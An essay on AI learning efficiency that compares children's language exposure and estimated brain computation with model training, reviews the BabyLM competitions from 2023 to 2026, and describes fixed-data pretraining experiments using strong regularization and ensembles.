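# Human-scale learning benchmarks as early signs of a more efficient AI paradigm

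## Learning efficiency and the human yardsticks

Learning efficiency is how much a learner learns relative to the resources it uses. A child masters a native language from something like 100 million words, and an adult works out a new video game in minutes, while the leading AI models are trained on trillions of words. Those models all share one paradigm, or basic approach to building AI, in which developers pretrain a large neural network on a very large general dataset, before it is given any particular task, and then refine it. Several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) compare AI systems with people on terms closer to human ones. BabyLM limits the training text to the number of words a child learns from. ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles and games, compares accuracy with cost, or an agent's number of moves with that of human players.

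A benchmark result might signal a learning method far more efficient than today's before that method becomes generally capable. The result is a signal only if it is much more likely when such a method is near than when it is not. A high score alone is not enough evidence, because ordinary engineering also raises scores.

### Kinds of efficiency

Data efficiency (many papers write "sample efficiency") is how little training data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. A model can easily be efficient with data but not with computation. In BabyLM's 2024 round, every model had to learn from 100 million words or fewer, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between the FLOP used to train a model and its average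 score. In effect, teams were making up for limited data with more computation. The organisers have since limited how many times a model may train on the same text. As Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) point out in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, children don't learn by going over every sentence hundreds of times, and training models this way favours teams with more computers.

The computation used to train a system should be counted separately from the computation used to run it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Conversely, a system can take little computation to train and a lot to run if it finds answers mainly by searching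 during the test.

Action efficiency compares the number of moves an agent needs in an unfamiliar environment with the number people need when they are also new to it. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without any records of human games, so it was as efficient as possible in its use of human-made examples. But it played about 5 million games against itself, while someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. A large pretrained model could show the opposite pattern, finishing a new game in very few moves after training on trillions of words.

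### The data-efficiency multiplier

To compare two methods on data, researchers can fix a score and ask how much data each method needs to reach it:

multiplier at score *s* = (data the reference method needs to reach *s*) ÷ (data the new method needs to reach *s*)

Suppose a standard model needs 1 billion words to get 70% on a grammar test, and a new design needs 100 million. The multiplier at that score is 10. If getting 80% takes the standard model 4 billion words and the new design 2 billion, the multiplier there is only 2. The multiplier therefore depends on the score at which it is measured, and a press release would presumably give the larger figure.

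"Data" is ambiguous here too. The word budget is the number of words in the training corpus, while exposure is the number of words processed during training, counting repeats. If the new design in the example went through its 100 million words ten times, its exposure was 1 billion words. If the standard model went through its text only once, the multiplier at 70% drops from 10 to 1 when measured by exposure. For networks of equal size, the two training runs would also take about the same amount of computation. The new design would still be a real achievement where text is scarce, but it wouldn't help someone who lacks computing power.

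A child's multiplier over a model probably varies as well. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compares how vocabulary grows with input in children and models. As children get older, they learn more words from the same amount of speech. Language models show constant proportional returns, even when researchers train them on speech addressed to children. If that holds up, the child's advantage widens with age, and a comparison based on a two-year-old's vocabulary would understate the advantage of older children.

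### The words a child hears

The figure of 100 million words is rounded up. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the account of the first round, starts from an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year. By age 12, the paper's cutoff, that comes to 24 to 84 million words.

Other papers give figures both below and above that range. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years; at that rate a child reaches about 57 million by age 12. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives 10 to 33 million by age three, which scales to 40 to 132 million by 12. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives about 10 million a year, or 120 million by 12. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) treats a million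 words a month as a soft upper bound, and the 2026 study of accelerating returns gives 100,000 to 1 million a month. Over twelve years, that last range comes to roughly 14 to 144 million, though the rate may not be constant.

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of about 350 million words by college, which implies nearly 20 million a year, well above the other estimates. The same paper warns that people receive their "tokens" in a rich setting, while models receive only text. This objection needs separate treatment later.

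The number of words a child hears is uncertain by a factor of ten. That uncertainty is small next to the gap between children and large models, but it matters a good deal for any claim that a model "matches a child" on 100 million words, because a child at the low end has heard about a seventh of that.

Training networks on as much language as a child hears does not make them learn as children do, either. *How poor is the stimulus?* tested how small networks turn statements into yes/no questions after training on 8.5 million words of speech to children, near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard. A learner can use the structure of the sentence and move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Children between three and five make many mistakes, but these usually fit the structural rule. The networks favored questions formed by moving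 the first auxiliary.

The figures for models are larger and less precise. BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on about 3.3 billion words, and DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022 (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even models with openly available weights now routinely train on trillions of tokens. For the leading closed models there are only guesses. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers used to process each token) and might have trained on about 60 tokens per parameter. That would be 27 trillion tokens, or roughly 20 trillion English words, which is 200,000 times BabyLM's allowance.

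*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. That looks a little high, since "trillions" is only four to five orders of magnitude more than 100 million. Using Nesov's guess makes the gap slightly more than five, and reaching six requires both his guess and one of the lowest estimates for children.

### A lifetime of computation

The yardstick for computation is much less certain, because nobody can directly measure a brain's FLOP count. Carlsmith estimated it in four ways. The first was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. The second was to take the computation artificial systems need to approximate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scale it up to the whole brain. The third was to use the brain's energy budget and the physical limits on computing to set an upper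 bound on its number of operations. The fourth was to work from the bandwidth of communication inside the brain.

Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of how much compute would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. They do not describe what the brain "really" computes, and Carlsmith asks readers to treat them as tentative.

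Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then, a person reaches 30 on roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The plausible range gives 10²² to 10²⁶, and the unlikely upper tail begins at 10³⁰. (This treats a life as the training run and charges nothing for evolution, which is open to dispute.)

Large training runs have now passed the middle of that range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, took almost 10²⁷ operations to train, over 50 million times as many as the first GPT in 2018. These figures appear in Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), an Italian newspaper blog post that relays a New York Times graphic based on estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

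Anthropic appears to use less training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Nesov suspects that the largest Claude models are exceptions.

| | One person | Current or recent leading models | Models' multiple of the person |
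|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 14–144 million words by age 12 | roughly 20 trillion words (a guess) | about 10⁵ to 10⁶ |
| Computation | about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30 (plausibly 10²² to 10²⁶) | from under 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁷ FLOP | from under 100 to almost 1,000, at the central estimate |

The gap in computation is far smaller than the gap in data, and at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range some Claude models show no gap at all. A child therefore has much more computation available per word than a language model uses in training. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for twelve years performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each of 100 million words. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 27 trillion tokens uses about 4 × 10¹² per token, a thousandth as much. The child's figure overstates the computation that goes to language, since the brain is also seeing, moving and keeping its balance.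 Still, the comparison suggests that a method with a child's data efficiency might need a lot of computation per word, so we shouldn't expect a method that needs less data to need less computation too. Gul and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify not capping computation in BabyLM, since by some estimates its entries are unlikely to exceed what a child's brain has available.

### Efficiency gains inside the current paradigm

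Today's approach is getting more efficient, which complicates the search for signs of a different one. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research. OpenAI's published figures for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, are consistent with this. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, scored on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

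Loss is a poor measure of learning efficiency, though. It measures how well a model predicts, but not how much data or computation went into training, so a falling loss could come from more of either or from better use of them. Loss also reflects only the first stage of training. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes, it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Labs also choose whether to publish their loss, and a small group with an unusual method may never do so.

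### Why a small group matters

The subject bears on AI risk mainly because few organisations can afford the enormous training runs that capable AI requires. As long as that is true, governments can watch those organisations, and rivals have some idea of who is close to an advance. An efficient method could let a little-known outside group advance suddenly, without a training run large enough for others to notice.

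Rules based on training-compute thresholds would be weak against a more efficient paradigm. When Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI developers, it called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, because strong models could fall below the higher threshold. On LessWrong, backslashN read the company's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Nesov was less alarmed, arguing that if a dangerous model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and this year's improvements cut that by a factor of three, its builders would still need 10²⁶.

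That reply works for a factor of three, but a method that needed only 10²⁴ FLOP, Carlsmith's central figure for a human lifetime, would use a tenth of even the lower threshold. A thousand graphics processors, which cost about $10,000 each in Carlsmith's 2020 report, could do that much computation in under four months at full speed.

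## BabyLM: language models trained on a child's number of words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on about as much text as a child hears. Researchers from universities and a few companies have run it since 2023. Every round has had two main tracks. Strict limits the training text to 100 million words, and Strict-Small limits it to 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. Entrants must start from random weights, so they can't take a large model and trim it down.

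### The rules and the corpus

The organisers supply a corpus, but since 2024 teams have been allowed to replace it with other text within the same word limit. Film subtitles made up 31% of the first corpus and child-directed speech only 5%. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* explains that the share of child-directed speech was small because the organisers knew of fewer than 10 million transcribed words of it. They later learned of more, and the 2024 version has about 29 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from subtitles, 15 million from the simplified English edition of Wikipedia, 8 million from British dialogue and 1 million from telephone calls. For 2026 the organisers filtered the corpus again, because researchers had found more hateful and toxic text in it than in the corpus used to train BERT.

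In the first two rounds, teams could repeat the text as often as they liked. The organisers defended this by saying that people also go back over their memories. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that nobody justified this comparison, which makes large assumptions about how children learn. In 2025, the organisers capped the number of words a model could see, counting repeats, at 100 million in Strict-Small and 1 billion in the other tracks. They did this to make training more realistic and to help teams with few computers. The cap usually allows ten passes over the corpus, which is still generous because an infant hears each sentence once.

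Teams must now also submit snapshots of the model taken during training, one for every million words up to 10 million, then one for every 10 million up to 100 million, and one for every 100 million after that. This lets the organisers compare how a model learns over time with how a child does.

The rules don't limit FLOP, so a team can still use more computation on each word. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), for example, passes text through the same layers several times.

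The word budget also has a loophole, because it limits the number of words but not their source. In 2024 one team had GPT-4 write stories in the vocabulary of a three- to four-year-old and trained on those. The 2026 rules allow a larger "teacher" model to write text for the entrant or grade its output. Any text the teacher writes counts toward the limit, and the rules forbid copying its internal probabilities, but the trillions of words the teacher itself learned from don't count.

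### What the tests ask

Most BabyLM tests give a model two or more pieces of text that differ in one respect, and the model scores a point if it assigns the highest probability to the right one. Under the track rules (BabyLM, 2026), teams may use any model design that can assign probabilities to text.

BLiMP tests grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 kinds of construction. In each pair, a model has to rate the grammatical sentence as more probable. In a made-up pair in BLiMP's style, it should prefer "The dogs near the gate bark" to "The dogs near the gate barks". Guessing would score 50%. For human comparison, 20 paid evaluators each judged five pairs from every set. Individually they scored about 89%, and their pooled judgements scored 96%. A supplement tests dialogue. For example, the answer to a question that begins "Can I" should begin with "You", not "I".

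EWoK, short for Elements of World Knowledge, tests knowledge of basic facts about how things and people behave. In an invented example, a model given "The cup is to the left of the plate" should assign a higher probability to "The plate is to the right of the cup" than to "The plate is to the left of the cup". Random guessing scores 50%.

In the entity-tracking test, a model reads about objects going into and out of numbered boxes and has to work out what a box contains. For instance, Box 1 holds a key and Box 2 an apple, and someone moves the key to Box 2. The model then chooses among five descriptions of Box 2's contents, and would score about 20% by guessing. The wrong descriptions include what the box held earlier and what its neighbour holds, so a model that repeats what it read last will often fail.

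Two further tests measure how closely a model resembles people. Both use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave a word before seeing it. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. People tend to slow down at words with high surprisal, so they would probably linger on the last word of "The children went outside to vote". The reading-time test correlates a model's surprisal at each word with how long people took to read that word or looked at it. The word-learning test uses surprisal across the training snapshots to estimate when the model learned each word, then correlates those points with the ages at which children learn the same words. If children say "ball" long before "because", a model that learned words in a humanlike order would also learn "ball" first.

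The organisers also test models on invented words. In one test, they compare a model's preferred past tense of "veed" ("ved", "veeded" or "vode") with the spread of answers people gave.

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Before testing a model on GLUE, teams fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of each task. The score therefore reflects both what the model learned from its 100 million words and what it can learn from those examples.

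### 2023: architecture and many repetitions

The first round drew 31 papers and 162 models, of which 118 were in Strict-Small. ELC-BERT, from two researchers at the University of Oslo, won both main tracks. Like other BERT models, it learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. In an ordinary BERT model, each layer works mainly on the output of the layer below. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, with the weights learned during training. ELC-BERT builds on LTG-BERT, an earlier network that combined several known improvements and probably accounts for much of ELC-BERT's success.

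Trained on 100 million words, ELC-BERT scored 85% on BLiMP, compared with 75% for the best baseline, OPT-125M. OPT-125M is a GPT-style model, which learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. ELC-BERT's overall score was 74, compared with 60 for OPT-125M and 71 for Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens.

The comparison with Llama 2, which appears in the abstract of the findings, is weaker than it sounds. A fifth of the overall score came from a test called MSGS, which checks which rule a model learns when its training examples fit two rules. Suppose every sentence labelled "yes" contains both "the" and an adjective, and every "no" sentence contains neither. The model then classifies sentences that contain just one of the two, and it scores well if it has learned the grammatical rule about adjectives instead of the superficial one about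 "the". On a scale from −1 to 1, ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Without MSGS, Llama 2 would have come out slightly ahead overall. The organisers had also removed test items with words that were rare or missing in the 10-million-word corpus, so Llama 2 did not benefit from its much larger vocabulary.

ELC-BERT's result is a good case for the data-efficiency multiplier. With 10 million words it scored 66 overall, and OPT-125M scored 60 with 100 million. The multiplier at that score is more than 10, counted by word budget. But ELC-BERT went through its 10 million words over 2,000 times, an exposure of about 20 billion words, while the baseline went through 100 million words 20 times, or 2 billion. Counted by exposure, the new method needed about ten times as much as the old one. (In the larger track ELC-BERT made over 450 passes.)

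Thirteen of the 31 teams tried curriculum learning, the year's most popular idea, which means presenting the text in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. They sorted it by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity and how hard a sentence was for another model to predict, and most found no consistent improvement. One team tested many curricula against careful controls and won an award for showing that none of them improved results consistently.

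### 2024: GPT-BERT

The second round had 31 papers again but only 64 models. GPT-BERT won both text tracks, and it is still the entry to beat.

GPT-BERT combines the two standard ways of training a language model. A BERT-style model normally predicts a hidden word at that word's own position, while a GPT-style model predicts the next word one position earlier, at the last word it has read. GPT-BERT moves the BERT-style prediction one position earlier too, so a single network with one set of weights can be trained on both tasks. Its developers prepared a copy of the training text for each task and drew from the two at random. About one part next-word prediction to seven parts filling in blanks worked well. A rival entry, AntLM, alternated between the tasks instead, with six passes of next-word prediction, 60 of filling in blanks and six more of next-word prediction. It scored lower than GPT-BERT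 but also beat the baselines.

Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT averaged 75.7 on the text tests, against 64.8 for the best baseline, LTG-BERT. Its score on BLiMP, the grammar test, was 86.1%, hardly higher than the best from the previous round. In 2023, one entry had reached 86%, and ELC-BERT, a close relative of LTG-BERT, had reached 85%. LTG-BERT scored only 69.2% as the baseline, but the organisers had trouble keeping its training stable.

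GPT-BERT's training text wasn't very childlike either. According to Bazin and colleagues, the team mixed the BabyLM corpus in equal parts with FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and Cosmopedia (textbook-like text written by a language model). Only about 10% of the mixture was child-directed speech.

The organisers then fitted a regression to see how average scores varied with each team's choice of methods. New training objectives were associated with a gain of 4.5 points, building a new dataset with 4.8, and changes of architecture with 3.5. Curriculum learning, again the most popular method, was associated with a loss of 3.6 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Attempts to build in linguistic knowledge were associated with a loss of 7.3 points.

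In a separate regression, the organisers found that scores rose by 2.7 points for each unit of the logarithm of training FLOP, a measure of computation, after allowing for track and basic design. This is a correlation, and teams with more computers may also have tuned their models better, but it fits what happened with ELC-BERT. Basic design made no significant difference. The best recurrent network, a type that reads text strictly in order and that most of the field has abandoned, did about as well as many transformers, the standard design.

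In a further track, teams could train on images as well as text. None of the three that entered beat the baselines. (Models that learn from what children actually see come up later.)

### 2025: a cap on repetition, and a baseline that mostly held

The third round was smaller, with 12 papers and 32 models. It had separate prizes for performance on language tasks and for resemblance to people (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

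Simple Diffusion won the language-task prize in Strict with a masked diffusion model. Such a model learns to restore text in which a varying share of the words, from a few to nearly all, has been hidden. It generates new text by starting with everything hidden and filling in the words over several steps. Simple Diffusion's contribution was to take word frequency into account when choosing which words to hide. AMLM-Hard-Decay won in Strict-Small with a related idea. An ordinary BERT-style model is trained with words hidden at random, and many of the blanks soon become too easy for it to learn from. AMLM-Hard-Decay keeps adjusting the selection during training to hide hard-to-predict tokens more often.

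The prizes for human likeness went to CLASS-IT, which fine-tunes a small model on examples of following instructions, and MoEP, which sends each token through only some of the network's modules. A new interaction track let models learn from a teacher. Its winner, BLM, wrote endings to stories and was trained by reinforcement learning, with a Llama model's grades for coherence, readability and creativity as rewards.

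The organisers had retrained GPT-BERT under the new cap as a baseline, and it held up very well.

| Round and track | Winner on language tasks | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 100 million words | ELC-BERT | 74 | 60 (OPT-125M) |
| 2023, 10 million words | ELC-BERT | 66 | 50 (OPT-125M) |
| 2024, 100 million words | GPT-BERT | 75.7 | 64.8 (LTG-BERT) |
| 2024, 10 million words | GPT-BERT | 70.4 | 61.6 (BabyLlama) |
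| 2025, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 (GPT-BERT) |
| 2025, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 (GPT-BERT) |

The tests changed every year, so the scores are comparable only within a row. In 2025 the winner in Strict scored more than 4 points below the previous year's method, and the winner in Strict-Small beat it by 1 point. Five of the six GPT-BERT results in the larger track are better than Simple Diffusion's, so for that track Charpentier and colleagues' table hardly supports their claim that diffusion is especially effective. BLM beat the interaction baseline by 0.3 points.

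These margins are small compared with the effect of the scoring method. The organisers scored the same trained GPT-BERT networks in two ways, using them either to fill in blanks or to predict the next word. One network scored 63.0 when filling in blanks and 57.8 when predicting the next word.

Human-likeness scores are harder to interpret. MoEP scored 31.5 with 10 million words, well above any baseline, but largely because of its result on the word-learning test. CLASS-IT won the Strict track with 20.4, although a GPT-BERT baseline scored 26.5.

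The link between computation and scores weakened once exposure was capped. The organisers found a positive correlation only in the interaction track and no strong relationship in the two main tracks. I would expect this from the cap itself, which removed the easiest way to turn computation into higher scores, so the weaker link doesn't mean that computation has stopped helping.

The cap also allows a cleaner multiplier. The organisers trained a plain GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, as a baseline, and it scored 55.4 on the language tasks with 100 million words. GPT-BERT scored 57.3 with 10 million. Both models went through their text ten times, so the multiplier is more than 10 whether one counts the words in the training text or the total words read. The organisers made little effort to tune GPT-2, so it is a weak reference. Even so, better engineering within the usual approach can apparently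 cut the data needed by a factor of ten at this scale, and anyone claiming a new paradigm would first have to show a larger reduction.

For the third year, curriculum learning was the most popular approach, but new objectives and architectures did better. The 2025 papers suggest that this is because training orders devised in advance rarely help. Choosing text based on the model's current state does help, for example by picking passages where its predictions are uncertain. Some simple choices also made a large difference. One team split words into meaningful parts such as stems and endings, instead of the usual statistical fragments, and reported improvements of about 20% on EWoK and 40% on entity tracking.

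### 2026: more languages, and a Chinese competition

For the fourth round, the organisers added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together from 100 million words. They also merged the image and interaction tracks into the main ones, since few teams had entered them and, as Gul and colleagues note, no interaction entry had beaten the models in the Strict track. GPT-BERT remained the main baseline. The organisers scheduled the workshop for late October in Budapest, at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), a paper on models that learn how to split words as they train, lists the official tests. These include the English part of Global PIQA, a surprise test of practical common sense that the organisers announced shortly before the deadline.

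*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition for Chinese that ran the same year. Models could train on at most 102 million words, repeated any number of times. Eighteen teams entered 28 models. The tests covered language understanding, knowledge of Chinese characters, and how well a model's internal activity predicts brain scans of people reading or listening.

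The BabyDragon team won overall with 61.5 points, thanks to a score of 91.6 on the character tests, where the best small baseline got 52.5. The team trained its model to predict the pronunciation of characters as an extra task, and added 6.8 million words of generated facts about how characters sound and what their parts are. In the team's own analysis, the model could judge whether two characters sound alike even for pairs that the added text never mentioned, so it had generalised. Its knowledge of the parts of characters depended much more on whether the added text had covered them.

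On language understanding the field was much closer. The winner, with 14 million parameters, scored 61.0, and the best of the organisers' small baselines scored 57.7. The winner's curriculum, which started with short sequences, added 1.3 points, so a curriculum can help. The winner also beat Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which trained on a vastly larger corpus and scored 57.8. This is weak evidence of general ability, because an older Chinese BERT, also trained on a large corpus, scored 66.0, and several of the tasks barely distinguish one system from another. On one of them, all the teams scored within 2.3 points of each other. The brain-scan track had the same problem, with less than 4 points between first and last.

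BabyDragon also tried adding GPT-BERT's mixture of exercises, but this lowered the score. The team attributes the drop to the Chinese tests rewarding only models that read in both directions. If so, part of GPT-BERT's success in English may come from how well it suits the English tests.

### How little computation these models use

The 2025 GPT-BERT baseline for 100 million words has about 120 million parameters. It trained for 12,330 steps with 131,072 tokens in each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. A common rule of thumb puts training at 6 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 to make a prediction, and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. So:

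6 × (1.2 × 10⁸ parameters) × (1.6 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A human brain does that much computation in about 20 minutes, by Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The baseline for 10 million words, which has 31 million parameters and was trained on 162 million tokens, took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or half a minute of brain computation. A network the size of the larger baseline that repeated its text 450 times, as ELC-BERT did, would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than a day of brain computation.

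By age 12, a child's brain has done about 300,000 times as much computation as was used to train the larger baseline. BabyLM has therefore tested models trained on a child's number of words but with far less computation, and its results can't show how much a model could learn from 100 million words with much more computation per word.

### Grammar comes cheaply, knowledge does not

GPT-BERT's 2024 scores show the split most clearly. Trained on 10 million words, it scored 81.2% on BLiMP, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the individual human score. Trained on 100 million, it got more than nine-tenths of the way. On EWoK, the 100-million-word model scored 58.4%, which was the best result of the round but only a sixth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Some teams had at first reported 60 to 70%, but most of their models dropped to between 50 and 60% when the organisers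 fixed how the scoring software handled ties.

Researchers knew this in outline before BabyLM began. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-style models on different amounts of text and found that 10 to 100 million words were enough for most of the grammatical features they tested. Common-sense knowledge and typical language-understanding tasks took far more. Bazin and colleagues compared models from nine studies and likewise found that much grammatical learning happens within the first 10 million words. Training on 100 million helps less than one might expect, and mostly on constructions the models already handled well.

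This makes BLiMP a poor measure of large gains in efficiency. ELC-BERT scored 85% with 100 million words and Llama 2 scored 84% with 2 trillion tokens, which would make ELC-BERT about 20,000 times as data-efficient. That figure is unreliable because the curve is so flat near the top that small differences in score correspond to enormous differences in data, and because BERT-style models tend to do better on BLiMP than GPT-style ones like Llama 2.

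Even the claim about grammar needs a qualification, because BLiMP covers common constructions. The small models do badly on the rarer ones cited by linguists who argue that children must have some inborn knowledge of grammar. On PoSH-Bench, which tests these constructions with sentence pairs, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words got 65%. It did little better than guessing on the pairs about forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. By about age five, after hearing something like 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

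The kind of text also affects the models less than it presumably affects children. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES and on the same amount of Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score, and other studies have found an advantage for one kind of text or the other. Bazin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learn differently from children. That inference is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Tsimane children in the Bolivian Amazon, for example, hear very little of it. But a 2025 entry found other evidence of a difference when it compared training snapshots with recordings of children. The children used "a" before "the", while the models learned "the" first.

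The organisers mention two possible explanations for the poor results on world knowledge. Current designs may learn patterns of language more easily than relations between things, or the corpus may not contain the knowledge, in which case no learning method could extract it. A child learns which side of a plate the cup is on by looking at it. A low EWoK score is therefore weak evidence of inefficient learning. A high score would be more interesting, provided that the training text didn't come from a larger model that could already answer the questions.

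That explanation applies less to entity tracking, because the passage contains everything a model needs. BLiMP scores rise steadily during training, but in the 2025 snapshots, entity tracking scores in the Strict track started high, fell and then rose again. The test is noisy, so *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats both it and EWoK as supplementary. Models trained on 100 million words are also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation, especially by saying too much or too little.

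The clearest gap is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Today's big models owe much of their usefulness to it. The organisers have wanted to test BabyLM entries this way since 2023, because fine-tuning every model on every task is slow, but each time the small models couldn't do it and the organisers kept the fine-tuning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the circuits behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The GPT-BERT baseline stops at 1.6 billion, so an ordinary transformer would probably reach the current cap before those circuits formed. An entry that could learn from its prompt anyway would be much more surprising than one that gained another point on BLiMP.

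## Pretraining with fixed data and unlimited compute

BabyLM limits the amount of text and, since 2025, how often a model may go through it. Another line of experiments limits only the text. Researchers choose a fixed set of it, spend as much computation as they like, and see how low the loss can go on text the model has never seen. They typically use 100 or 200 million tokens. (A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, somewhat less than BabyLM's larger budget.)

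*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) is motivated more by a coming shortage of text than by how children learn. It cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by about 3% while the computation used for pretraining quadruples. If that continues, developers will have too little new text to make full use of their chips.

### Why repetition stops working

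Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained a 300-million-parameter model in the ordinary way on 200 million tokens of web text. Going through the text several times lowered the loss on new text, but after enough passes that loss began to rise, while the loss on the training text kept falling. The model was overfitting. It had more parameters than there were training tokens, so it could memorise details of particular pages, which made its predictions on other text worse.

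*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on the same text for up to four passes was almost as good as training on fresh text, with rapidly shrinking gains after that. The formula from that work predicts that loss will keep falling however many passes are added, but Kim and colleagues point out that it was fitted without most of the runs that overfit.

Larger models didn't solve the problem either. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this standard recipe was about 3.75, which means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of roughly 1 in 43.

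### Strong regularization, then many models

Regularization techniques discourage memorising. Weight decay, the one that mattered most here, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, so quirks of a single page tend to fade while common patterns survive. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues searched for the best value at each model size, along with the best number of passes and learning rate (the size of each update). For the two largest models, the best weight decay was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting.

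With these settings, larger models were reliably better again. The four sizes they tested fit a simple curve:

loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the curve predicts that even an infinitely large model would have a loss no lower than 3.43. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by this limit instead of by the loss at a fixed amount of compute, because they assume compute is unlimited. The curve fits three constants to only four points, which is weak evidence for a limit at infinite size, though repeating the exercise with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

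Kim and colleagues then tried an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Each model had 300 million parameters and started from different random weights. Three of them together achieved a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. This is probably because text contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on only some of them, while models trained separately pick up different ones. When they trained ten networks jointly, as if they were one model, the loss improved by only 0.02.

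Models that are worse individually can make a better ensemble. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay raised the loss of a single 300-million-parameter model from 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the predicted limit for a large ensemble of such models from 3.34 to 3.27. If both the number of members and their size could grow without limit, the predicted loss would be 3.17.

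### From a lower loss to a multiplier

Kim and colleagues converted these losses into data-efficiency multipliers by running the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitting a curve to the results. They used the curve to estimate how many tokens the standard recipe would need to match each improved recipe.

| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Predicted limiting loss | Multiplier at the limit | Multiplier of the best trained model |
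|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 (one model, 1.4 billion parameters) |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 (five models, 1.4 billion parameters each) |

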